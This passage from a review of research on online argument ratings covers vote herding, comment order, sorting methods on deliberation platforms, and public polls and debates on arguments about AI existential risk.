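Deltas have other problems as a measure of quality. They often depend on one reader, so that reader's quirks may not average out. The reader may give a delta to a weak argument because they were already wavering, or withhold one from a strong argument because they are stubborn. People who post have invited others to challenge them, so they are probably more open to persuasion than most. A convincing argument for a false claim can also earn a delta, as the COVID-19 study suggests.

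Durmus and Cardie cite 2016 research by Tan and colleagues that linked persuasion on ChangeMyView to both the language people used and the pattern of their exchanges. Users may therefore award a delta for patient replies over several rounds, which would make it hard to tell how good any single comment was.

### Upvotes on Reddit

Reddit's records show how many votes a comment received, but not what the voters thought or who held back. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked users directly. The title refers to the theory that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more people. The survey analysis used 439 responses from 58 members of twelve political communities on the site. For each topic, participants chose the view they agreed with, estimated whether most of the community agreed,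 and said how likely they would be to post it or to upvote someone else's comment that expressed it.

When participants agreed with a view, they said they would probably upvote it 83.0% of the time if they thought most of the community shared it, but only 65.4% of the time if they thought most did not. If real votes followed this pattern, upvotes would exaggerate majorities. Suppose a community of 100 is split 70 to 30, everyone knows which side is larger, and people consider upvoting only comments they agree with. A comment for the majority view would get about 58 upvotes and one for the minority view about 20, so a 70% majority would look like 75%.

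This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07) once Zhao and colleagues controlled for other factors, including how strongly participants agreed with the view. Strength of agreement did clearly predict upvoting. Participants also only imagined voting, and they did so on bare opinions. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the arguments or ask whether people would upvote a good case for a view they reject.

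People were much less willing to post than to upvote. They said they would probably post only 27.9% of the views they thought were in the minority. A ranking of comments can include only arguments that somebody posted, so the best argument for an unpopular view may be missing.

### Readers' votes and editors' choices

Some newspapers let their staff highlight the comments they value most, so crowd votes can be compared with staff judgments. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, studied 1.2 million comments on the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. In 1,511 discussions, staff or volunteer moderators had pinned at least one comment to the top. The researchers compared the pinned comments with an equal number of the most upvoted comments.

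They measured the overlap by dividing the number of comments on both lists by the number on at least one. If a discussion has two pinned comments and one of them is among the two most upvoted, the lists share one of three different comments, for an overlap of 33%. The average overlap was 59.5%, or 54.8% when they ranked comments by upvotes minus downvotes. For the *New York Times*, they cite an earlier finding of 17.2%.

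The Austrian figure probably overstates how much readers and editors agree. Readers see pinned comments first, so they have more chances to upvote them, and editors may notice a comment because it already has many upvotes.

Readers and editors also had somewhat different preferences. Editors more strongly favored longer, more positive comments with more varied vocabulary, while readers gave more weight to how closely a comment matched the article and how many followers its author had. A large following might reflect a record of good comments, but it could also win votes for a bad comment.

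Longer comments got slightly more upvotes but a larger increase in downvotes, so length would help a comment on a site that counts only upvotes and could hurt it on one that also counts downvotes. Later comments got fewer votes of both kinds, probably because fewer people saw them.

Editors' choices are an imperfect independent measure of argument quality, because a newspaper may pin a comment for being friendly or likely to start a civil discussion. The features that Böwing and Gildersleve measured, such as sentence count and vocabulary, also say little about whether a comment's reasons support its claim. Their results show that a crowd and a newsroom often choose different comments, but not which chose the better arguments.

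### Whether pro/con structure helps

There are good reasons to expect a pro/con tree to improve voting. It puts objections directly under the claim they answer, and in the debate experiments people judged facts more accurately when they heard both sides. Kialo's moderators also remove material that isn't an argument, whereas votes in an ordinary thread also go to jokes and news. Chaudoin and colleagues argue that threads arranged by time make discussion shallow. They describe a class of 15 doctoral students who produced 122 claims in a week on Kialo, but they didn't compare it with a class using an ordinary forum.

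Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023), in *BCause*, did compare the two formats. They assigned 216 online workers to groups of 18, each of which discussed a question using one of four designs:

- a chronological chat with "like" and "thank you" buttons
- the same buttons, with posts organised into positions and arguments for and against them
- the pro/con layout with tools for reflection, such as a slider for stating how far you agree with a position before arguing about it
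- the pro/con layout with the reflection tools and direct replies

Anastasiou and De Liddo conclude that pro/con structure and reflection tools together made discussions less polarised and more cohesive, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the structure. Each design had only three groups, and people in the same group read one another's posts, so the effective sample is smaller than the 216 participants.

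More importantly for crowd ratings, the participants rated their own experience, such as whether they could assess the evidence. A tree could help people find and understand objections without making their votes any fairer. Neither the Kialo nor the BCause results show a smaller belief effect in a tree than in a thread. Structure also affects the order in which people read the arguments, which researchers have studied by simulating reading on Kialo.

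The better argument for structuring a debate is that voters answer a more precise question. A Kialo vote combines truth and relevance in a single score, but it covers only one claim and how that claim bears on the one above it. A Reddit vote is a single up or down judgment of a whole comment, which may contain several claims and reasons. Sites can also make the question more precise without arranging claims in a tree, for example by asking about agreement and quality separately.

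### Who is missing from the records

People who vote or comment can differ a lot from those who only read. Böwing and Gildersleve cite figures showing that women made up 45% of *Der Standard*'s online readers but only 20% of its active commenters. On Reddit's main forum for American politics, Zhao and colleagues classified 74.4% of the links people posted as liberal, although only 58.6% of the active members they surveyed called themselves liberal. Moderators also removed between 16.0% and 41.5% of posts in the communities that Zhao and colleagues studied, with the highest share on ChangeMyView.

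Differences in turnout can distort a rating even if every voter is honest. Suppose an argument for banning an AI system has 1,000 readers who support the ban and 1,000 who oppose it. If 20% of the supporters vote it up and 5% of the opponents vote it down, it gets 200 upvotes and 50 downvotes. The site would show 80% approval even though readers were evenly divided on the ban.

Many debate.org users left most of their profile blank, so Durmus and Cardie could study the effect of ideology only among voters who had declared one. Those voters probably care more about politics than the rest, so the 80.4% figure may be too high for the site as a whole.

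Records like these are good evidence of how people vote on a particular site. They can show, for example, that voters rarely agree or that they mostly side with their own camp. To find out how an argument's side or author affects its ratings, researchers need to change one of the two and keep everything else the same. A site could do this by randomly assigning visitors to see different versions of an argument. It could also ask a random sample of readers to vote, which would show how much its usual voters differ from its other readers.

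## Experiments on visible votes and the order of arguments

A comment may have many up votes because it is good or because people copied earlier votes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the displayed votes. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an early artificial up vote, an early artificial down vote or neither. Random assignment made the three groups about equally good, so any later difference in their scores came from the artificial votes.

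An artificial up vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote it up, which would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%, for example. The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended up with scores 25% higher on average. An increase of that size would raise a comment's score from 40 to 50, enough to pass a comment that scored 45, but it would raise a score of 10 only to 12.5.

Artificial down votes had no such lasting effect. Some people responded with more down votes and others with up votes, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. Voting for one's own argument would therefore have been a better way to rig a ranking on this site than voting against a rival's.

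According to Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the early artificial votes both attracted more voters and changed how people voted. The researchers found little sign that these votes attracted a different kind of voter, such as people who vote everything up. The share of up votes changed even within the same groups of users, so at least some people seem to have changed their opinion of the comment.

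MIT News reports that early up votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no herding on stories about economics, IT, fun or general news. A user could post an argument about regulating AI under either politics or IT, so these results don't settle how much herding to expect in debates about AI. Matthew Jackson, an economist who was not involved in the study, asked whether a topic's subjectivity or emotional content might explain the pattern. If subjectivity explains it, arguments about what an AI system should value may be more prone to herding than arguments about what it can do.

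### The same songs in separate markets

Music Lab, an earlier experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, tested how seeing other people's choices affects a whole ranking. Stoddard (2015) describes the design in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*. Visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine copies of the site. Eight copies ranked the songs by downloads within that copy and displayed the download counts. The ninth showed the songs in random order without counts, and its downloads served as the measure of each song's quality.

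Popularity didn't depend only on the songs, because songs with the largest share of downloads in one of the eight copies got little attention in another. The best songs usually did well and the worst usually did badly, but those in between could end up almost anywhere in the ranking. A real website has only one run, so its users can't see which of its popular items would have failed in another run.

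Stoddard reports that Krumme and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that the download counts influenced which songs people listened to but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If arguments work the same way, displayed votes mainly affect which arguments people read and have little effect on how they judge them. But the experiment on comments suggests that displayed votes can change those judgments too. Perhaps the results differ because people find it easier to tell whether they like a song than whether a comment is right.

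Music Lab also measured quality by a crowd's taste, though the people in that crowd couldn't see what others chose. That is reasonable for songs, but an argument that most people like could still be a bad one, even when they judge it independently.

### Comments at the top of a long list

In *Order, order!*, Van Dalen reports an experiment on the order of comments in an online discussion. In autumn 2020, a representative sample of 1,200 Danes saw 60 comments on sexism or on legalising euthanasia and liked the ones they approved of. One version of the list put comments of low deliberative quality at the top. Another placed comments that took a clear stand higher. Van Dalen compared these with lists that placed the same kinds of comment at random.

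Comments near the top got more likes than those further down, whatever their deliberative quality. On both topics, the low-quality comments got more likes when they were at the top than when they were scattered through the list. Deliberative quality seems to cover civility as well as reasoning, so a rude comment could score badly even if its argument was sound. That doesn't affect the comparison between lists, which involves the same kind of comment in different places.

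People may have stopped reading before the end. Suppose 100 people read the first comment and 20% of them like it, while 30 people reach the fortieth and 50% like it. The first comment gets 20 likes and the fortieth gets 15, so a site that shows only the number of likes would make the first look more popular, even though a larger share of readers liked the fortieth.

In the euthanasia discussion, the order also affected how good participants thought the debate was and whether they came away irritated or optimistic, but it had no such effects in the discussion of sexism. It didn't affect the quality of the comments participants wrote themselves on either topic. Van Dalen's conference abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's hard to say how much moving a comment a few places in the list would change its total.

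### When the better answer stays in second place

*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) used questions with known answers to measure how position and quality combine. The researchers paid online workers to do ten small tasks, such as estimating the number of dots in a picture or how many times larger one shape was than another. One group of 596 people typed in their own estimates. Two other groups, with 586 and 587 people, each chose the better of two answers that the researchers had generated and ordered at random.

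People who knew nothing about the order chose the first answer 52% of the time. People in the other group, who saw a label calling the first answer the most popular, chose it 59% of the time. The label was false, so it gave them no information about which answer was better.

Burghardt and colleagues explain these choices with a model that has three parts. Some people choose at random, some take the first answer whatever it is, and the rest form their own estimate and choose the answer closer to it:

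chance of choosing the first answer = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

Here r is the chance that a person chooses at random, in which case she picks the first answer half the time. If she doesn't choose at random, p is the chance that she takes the first answer automatically. If she does neither, s is the chance that she judges the first answer to be better.

In the best fits, the label lowered the probability of choosing at random (r) from 0.28 to 0.08 and raised the probability of automatically taking the first answer (p) from 0.05 to 0.21. The share of people who ignored quality fell slightly, from about 32% to 27%. But unlike random choices, automatic choices of the first answer don't cancel out in a large crowd.

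The model shows when a better answer can overtake a worse one listed above it. Let q be the share of people who prefer the better answer among those who actually compare the two. Leaving aside the random choices, which split evenly, the better answer gets a share of (1 − p) × q. It wins more votes than the answer above it if that share exceeds one half:

(1 − p) × q > ½, so q > 1 / (2(1 − p))

If 20% of people automatically choose the first answer and the worse answer is listed first, the worse answer gets 20 automatic votes in a crowd of 100. The better answer then needs more than 50 of the other 80 votes to win a majority, so q, the share of those 80 people who choose it, has to exceed 1 / (2 × 0.8), or 62.5%.

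The table gives the share needed for the values of p that Burghardt and colleagues estimated. People relied on the label far more when estimating numbers of dots than when comparing shapes and lines. They also chose at random more often on the dot tasks, which suggests they found those tasks harder.

| Condition | People who take the first answer automatically (p) | Share of the rest who must prefer the better answer |
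|---|---|---|
| No label, all tasks | 5% | 53% |
| "Most popular" label, shapes and lines | 15% | 59% |
| "Most popular" label, all tasks | 21% | 63% |
| "Most popular" label, dots | 36% | 78% |

Suppose voters choose between the two arguments for telling people when AI has helped to decide about their benefits, the one about appeals and the one about being a number in a machine. 20% of voters choose whichever argument is on top, and 60% of the rest prefer the appeals argument. If the machine argument is on top, it gets 20 votes out of 100 from the first group and 32 from the other 80 voters, so it wins by 52 to 48 and stays on top. If the appeals argument had been on top, it would have won by 68 to 32.

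Early votes therefore matter a lot, because an argument that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Suppose people vote one at a time, and the site always puts the leader first and breaks ties at random. If the arguments start level, the machine line gets permanently stuck on top about 10% of the time. With a head start of 10 votes, this happens about 59% of the time, and with 200 it is almost certain. An argument can get a head start without any cheating, just by being posted a day earlier.

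Burghardt and colleagues simulated up to 20,000 votes and also found that when two answers were close in quality, the worse one was often still ranked first at the end. The better answer reliably won when the gap was large. This matches Music Lab, where success was predictable only for the best and worst songs.

The model came from perceptual tasks, so its values of p may not carry over to arguments. Reading two arguments takes longer than glancing at two numbers, so people might be more inclined to settle for the first. But voters on a public site choose to be there and may take more care than workers who were paid 50 cents regardless of their answers. The experiment also put the "most popular" label only on the first answer, so it didn't test whether the label would help the second.

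The difference between the tasks may matter most for debates about AI. If people rely more on displayed popularity when they can't easily check an answer, an early lead in votes could help a technical argument about how to audit a model more than an argument about everyday experience.

### Reading part of a debate

Order can also affect which arguments a reader accepts, because she may stop before she reaches the objection to one of them. Young, Joglekar and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*, simulated this on 4,365 debate trees from Kialo. A small tree with the same structure as their worked example shows the method:

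- A: Governments should tell applicants when software has scored their forms.
- B, for A: People can appeal a mistake only if they know how the decision was made.
- C, against B: Applicants can already appeal any decision without knowing how it was made.
- D, for C: The appeal form asks only for a name and the date of the decision.
- E, for B: An applicant who doesn't know about the software won't ask what data it used.

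The simulated reader accepts a claim unless an objection defeats it, and an objection to a reason also defeats whatever that reason supports. A reader of the whole tree therefore rejects A and B because of C, and accepts C, D and E. Suppose E is older than C, and a reader who starts with the oldest claims stops after A, B and E. She accepts all three, although she would reject A and B if she read the whole tree. If she starts with the most liked claims instead, and C has more likes than E, she reads A, B and C and accepts only C.

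Young and colleagues compared the claims a reader accepts with the claims that win in the full debate. They measured the overlap as the number of claims in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The overlap is 1/5 for the reader who stopped at E and 1/3 for the one who stopped at C. The averages below are for readers who stopped after five claims.

| Reading order | Average overlap after five claims |
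|---|---|
| Oldest first, jumping between threads | 17% |
| Oldest first, one thread at a time | 20% |
| Highest rated first, one thread at a time | 22% |

The figures are low partly because the trees averaged 29 claims, and readers can't accept a winning claim they haven't read. Sorting by votes did beat sorting by time, as Young and colleagues conclude, but staying in one thread helped more than using the votes. Votes also can't help much where there are none. *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates* (Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least half of the 377,182 claims in a later copy of Kialo had no votes.

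Young and colleagues report that Kialo, unlike its classroom version, hid earlier votes from people as they voted, so herding should have distorted these votes less than those on most sites.

But their rules for deciding which claims win are harsh. If B is a reason for A, one unanswered objection to B defeats A, even when people have given many other good reasons for A. Even a weak objection wins if nobody has replied to it. Thieyre and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with methods that give each claim a score between 0 and 1. The score starts from the claim's impact votes, then rises with the strength of the claims that support it and falls with the strength of those against it.

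In one of these methods, a claim that starts at 0.5 drops to 0.25 when a reader sees an objection that also starts at 0.5. If she then reads an equally strong reply to the objection, the objection weakens and the claim recovers to 0.375. Her opinion of the claim therefore depends on whether she stops after the objection or after the reply.

Thieyre and colleagues compared seven reading orders on 2,959 debates. They focused on the thesis and the claims directly below it, since most readers want to judge these. The best order covered each level of the tree before going deeper and alternated between the highest-rated claims for and against. With this order, a reader could rank the main claims correctly after reading 17% to 50% of a typical debate, depending on the scoring method.

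Reading the oldest claims first did badly, and under one scoring method the reader's error grew before it shrank. The error peaked when she had read about 11% of the debate. At that point, 62% of the claims she had read were on the pro side, compared with 54% when she alternated. Thieyre and colleagues think people who start debates tend to add arguments for their own thesis first. If so, a hurried reader who starts with the oldest claims would see mostly one person's case.

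The best reading order also depended on what the researchers wanted the reader to judge. When they counted every claim equally, reading one thread to its end worked best, as Young and colleagues had found. A reader deciding whether to ban an AI system would probably do better to read across the top of the tree, while someone checking a single objection would do better to follow its thread.

Unlike real readers, these simulated readers have no opinions of their own and never forget what they've read. The starting scores also come from Kialo's voters, so if voters' beliefs affected their votes, those beliefs affect the results for every reading order.

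### Evidence that popularity is less distorted

Stoddard used real voting records to estimate how much an article's position and displayed score distort its popularity. Every ten minutes for two weeks in 2014, he recorded the votes on articles in five Reddit communities and on Hacker News, a similar site about technology. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the site showed every article to the same number of people and hid the votes.

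To estimate this, Stoddard's model separated the effect of each article from the effects of its position, its age and, in most cases, its displayed score. Suppose an article in tenth place gets as many votes in ten minutes as one in first place, but only a quarter as many people look that far down. If nothing else differs, the model treats the tenth-place article as four times as good. Stoddard checked the method on Music Lab, where it closely predicted which songs people would download from the random list.

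Quality in this sense correlated with the final score at 0.80 on Hacker News and at 0.54 to 0.75 in the Reddit communities, compared with 0.57 in Music Lab. Few mediocre articles became the most popular in their community, and few of the best ended up with low scores. But articles of similar quality could receive very different scores, as the model of Burghardt and colleagues predicts.

The results cover only articles that got a reasonable amount of attention. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 reached its main ranking. Stoddard also cites a study by Gilbert in which more than half of the popular images on Reddit had failed at least once when someone else posted them earlier. An argument near the top of such a site may well deserve its rank, but one that nobody voted on may be just as good.

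Stoddard also found that early position strongly affected an article's final votes. He compared Hacker News articles that had exactly three votes when they entered the main ranking, within half an hour of being posted. The page they landed on depended partly on what else people had posted at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

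Stoddard's definition of quality also limits what the correlations show about arguments. Equal exposure and hidden votes would remove the order effect and herding but not the belief effect, so a bad argument for the majority's side could still count as high quality. The correlations show that popularity on these sites mostly reflects what their users like, which may or may not be good reasoning.

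Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tested whether the order of search results changes people's opinions. They gave 364 people a page of ten results, five for each side, on a topic they had only mild views about, such as whether zoos should exist. Some participants saw the two sides mixed, while others saw all the results for one side first.

People clicked on the first result about 55% of the time and on results ranked sixth or lower about 15% of the time. But their opinions changed by about the same amount whatever the order, just over one point on a seven-point scale. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the order had no effect as if it had one.

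This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main test measured how far people moved and ignored the direction. If everyone moves by one point, the average change is one point whether half of them move towards each side or 80% move towards the side at the top of the page. The test could therefore have missed a shift towards the top side, which is the effect most people would worry about.

Order could still matter in a longer list, even if it had no effect here. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page, which is enough to skim ten titles and summaries but not 60 comments. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards the view supported by most of the results they examined, and in a long list, the order largely determines which results people examine.

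Other studies of order and opinion also give mixed results. *Sorting the News* describes an experiment with two large national samples in which ranking news by popularity had political effects that depended on the partisan make-up of the group whose preferences produced the ranking. *Why does comment presentation order matter for the effects of user comments* (2021) tested whether it matters if comments appear before or after a news article, and got inconclusive results with 325 participants.

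### How deliberation platforms order proposals

Public consultations can produce far longer lists than these experiments used. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) examined 19 consultations in which people posted and approved proposals online. The median consultation had 628 proposals, the largest had 18,859, and even the smallest had 83, which few participants could read in full.

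Janssens and Van De Putte also reviewed how eight platforms sort proposals and found no standard approach. Adhocracy+ and Your Priorities sort by date unless the user changes the setting. Decidim uses a random order while people are evaluating proposals, then sorts by number of approvals. Six of the eight platforms let users put the most approved proposals first. The platforms rarely explain their choice of order.

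Polis avoids a single ranked list by showing each participant a different small selection of statements. But on most platforms, the order of arguments is likely to affect the result. Janssens and Van De Putte base this claim mainly on studies of search engines, where many people never look past the first page. Van Dalen's experiment is more direct evidence, since its participants read and approved comments on public issues.

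When a platform shows the newest proposals first, people can gain attention by posting just before the deadline or by reposting the same idea every other day. Sorting by approvals can create a feedback loop that keeps a mediocre proposal above better ones that too few people have seen.

Janssens and Van De Putte also object that sorting by approvals can give one group all the top places, even if everyone has read every proposal. Suppose 100 people consider 30 proposals, and 45 of them approve the ten X proposals, 35 approve the ten Y proposals, and 20 approve the ten Z proposals. The X proposals then take the first ten places, although the other 55 people approved none of them. Janssens and Van De Putte compare sorting by approvals with two alternatives.

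| Sorting method | First five places | People with an approved proposal in the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals first | X, X, X, X, X | 45 |
| Proportional to group size | X, Y, X, Y, Z | 80 |
| Maximum coverage | X, Y, Z, X, Y | 100 |

They prefer maximum coverage while people are still discussing the proposals, because minorities should be heard whatever their size. They prefer proportional sorting for setting a meeting's agenda, which should reflect how many people support each idea.

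They also doubt that approvals are a good guide to quality at this stage, because members of the same group are likely to vote alike and unusual proposals are harder to judge than familiar ones.

Their case is about proposals, where a count of approvals at least measures support, but it may be even stronger for lists of arguments. If both camps can tell their own side's good arguments from its bad ones, maximum coverage would put a good argument from each camp near the top. Sorting by approvals could instead fill the first page with the majority's arguments, so that readers would see its bad ones before the minority's best.

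Maximum coverage could also place an eccentric idea near the top when only a handful of people support it. Janssens and Van De Putte accept that a platform could require a minimum number of approvals first. The right minimum would be hard to choose on a site where early votes attract more votes, since a good proposal might miss it only because few people had seen it.

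## Ratings of arguments about AI

Most of the experiments above used arguments about subjects such as abortion, gun control and health. There is little direct evidence on arguments about AI. In one informal set of polls, members of the American public rated a list of arguments about AI, and a few other studies recorded whether people changed their minds after an article, a talk or a debate. None of these studies was designed to compare ratings with argument quality.

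### The AI Impacts polls

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote the AI Impacts list of ten arguments that AI could destroy or disempower humanity. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, to see whether the arguments they found least convincing would also fail to convince the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results.

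Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the eleven arguments came from the list, and the other was a control. The control was presented like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

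The control is in effect a planted flaw, because AI's usefulness for making music is no reason to fear for humanity. It still ranked third out of eleven for how compelling it was, but third from the bottom for raising people's estimates.

AI Impacts calls this result a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But participants may have found the music claim compelling because it is plausible as a claim about music, and the question didn't ask how well it supported the conclusion. If so, they were less confused than they appear, but their ratings still put an irrelevant reason near the top.

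The ranking is also uncertain. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, and all eleven averages fell between 2 and 3. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, two averages would need to differ by about 0.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. That is half the range the averages fell in, so the control might well have ranked sixth in a second poll.

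### Which arguments changed people's estimates

In the main round, 20% of the 500 participants (about 100) raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so it's unclear whether the arguments as a group had any effect.

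For a single argument, those percentages mean about nine people moved up and seven moved down, so the order in the table below could depend on a few answers.

| Effect on people's estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | AI could give some people the power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic; AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies; events could move too fast for people to control |
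| Raised them less | AI could dominate humans as a cleverer species; capable AI agents could pursue goals that are bad for humans; people could hand over most decisions to AI |
| Near the bottom | Developers don't understand how AI systems work inside; AI could intensify harmful competition; anything with large impacts brings large risks; the music control |
| Lowest | Experts think there is a substantial chance of disaster |

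The arguments rated near the bottom were the ones Grace and Young considered worst. This is the closest the polls come to comparing the ratings with an outside standard, and the public did reasonably well. But Grace and Young also wrote the arguments, and they may have argued less persuasively for the ones they thought were weak.

Expert opinion probably came last because it mentioned a lower risk of human extinction than many participants expected. As a commenter on the AI Impacts post points out, the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. Participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so many of them learnt that experts were less worried than they were. It was sensible for them to lower their estimates, and doing so doesn't show that they thought the argument was bad.

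The LessWrong readers who voted on the original list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, had also ranked expert opinion last, but apparently for different reasons. None of those who explained their low opinion of that argument said the 5% figure was lower than they had expected.

### Counterarguments and sliders

In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, even though they often said the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks this happened because each argument came with a list of counterarguments. For example, the argument about the speed of events had a note below it that AI might not cause very rapid change. Among the 40 people in the polls who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

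This comparison is between rounds, so the groups could have differed in some other way. But the explanation is plausible, and a split of 21 to 7 is less likely to be chance than the 100 to 75 in the main round. The counterarguments also came last. One commenter suggested following each with a reply, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave the effect of the argument itself.

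People who lowered their estimates after reading an argument for the risk weren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone who assumes there must be a strong case for worrying about AI, and then reads a short argument along with two or three objections to it, may reasonably conclude that the case is weaker than she thought.

How people entered their estimates also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return to exactly the same point. The poll would count someone as persuaded if they meant to answer 26% both times but stopped the slider at 29% the second time.

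People who used buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything. Young suggests that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A website could make its users look more or less afraid of AI just by changing how they enter their estimates.

AI Impacts describes the project as "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. Many individual answers were hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling, lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%, and commented that most people expect AI to turn out well.

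The polls can be used to test for a belief effect, because participants gave their first estimate before they rated the argument. AI Impacts has made the data public, so someone could check whether people who were already worried gave higher ratings. They would also need to check whether worried people rated the music control higher, which would suggest that these people were rating the conclusion and ignoring the reason.

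Another useful addition would be a text expected to have a large effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people gave their views before and after reading one of five kinds of packet about AI. Four described one of two types of AI system in either human-like or plainer language. The fifth, called Doomsday, contained articles about severe, large-scale risks, and the researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change views enough for them to detect. Without such a check, a small average change like the one in the AI Impacts polls could mean either that the arguments were weak or that the poll couldn't measure their effect.

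### Which side most people are on

The belief effect favours arguments for the majority's view, but which view has a majority depends on the conclusion's wording. Most participants in the AI Impacts polls thought a catastrophe was unlikely. But in a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These answers are consistent, because an 11% chance of catastrophe would be ample reason to act.

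Suppose a website asks people to rate the argument that companies are cutting corners on safety because they are racing to build more powerful AI. If the argument ends "so AI will probably destroy humanity", most raters will disagree with the conclusion and may give it a lower rating. If it ends "so governments should treat the risk as a priority", about 70% will agree. That is just above two-thirds, the majority at which a bad argument on the popular side overtakes a good one on the other side in the earlier model. The belief effect could therefore raise or lower the rating of the same reason, depending on the conclusion attached to it.

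The model's threshold assumes that people on both sides hold strong views, but people can agree with a broad poll statement without much conviction. Support for the statement also varies a lot between crowds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the YouGov result with two others. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in 2024. At a public talk about the risk at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of those surveyed agreed with it before the talk began. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since AI advanced considerably between the surveys, and the national figure may also have changed since 2023.

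Forum users differ from the general public in that many chose to join a site where people already discuss these arguments, and some have firm views. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post about the 2023 Munk Debate, von Wendt admits to being "heavily biased" and unwilling to stop taking the risk seriously. A commenter who preferred the sceptics' arguments, and called the site an echo chamber, soon noticed "a wave of downvotes". The belief effect could explain the downvotes, but the commenter had also been rude about the site, and one thread is weak evidence of how its users vote in general.

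### Audiences that vote before and after

At the Munk Debate, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI is an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were prepared to change their minds, but support for the motion fell only from 67% to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

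Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change. Even if exactly the same people voted both times, the totals are consistent with anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience switching sides. At the upper limit, all 33% who had opposed the motion would have switched to supporting it, while 36% switched the other way. In the main AI Impacts poll, for comparison, 35% of people changed their estimates, but the increases exceeded the decreases by only five percentage points.

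People who watched the debate closely also disagreed about who had argued better. Von Wendt thought LeCun and Mitchell had far weaker arguments, such as that people had always been afraid of new technology, but came across as quite convincing. The commenter who complained of an echo chamber thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and Tegmark had relied on straw men. Yet this commenter moved slightly towards Bengio's view, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had made only points the commenter already knew and accepted. This listener would therefore have counted for LeCun and Mitchell in a vote on who argued better, but for Bengio's side in a count of changed minds.

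Letting people say that they are undecided makes the totals easier to interpret, but it also means that a side can gain support without persuading any opponents. VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier American debate on the motion "Don't trust the promises of artificial intelligence". Before it began, 30% were for the motion, 41% were against and 29% were undecided, so either side could have gained a lot of support from the undecided group alone. The Munk figures add up to 100% without an undecided group, so they may include people who had no real opinion and more or less guessed.

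The Harvard talk shows more clearly who changes their mind. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk if nobody restrains AI companies rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

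| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People who knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, although they had started with similar ones. A count of changed minds therefore depends heavily on how many newcomers are in the audience. The experts may have already taken the arguments into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that they may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models may understand human values well because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates.

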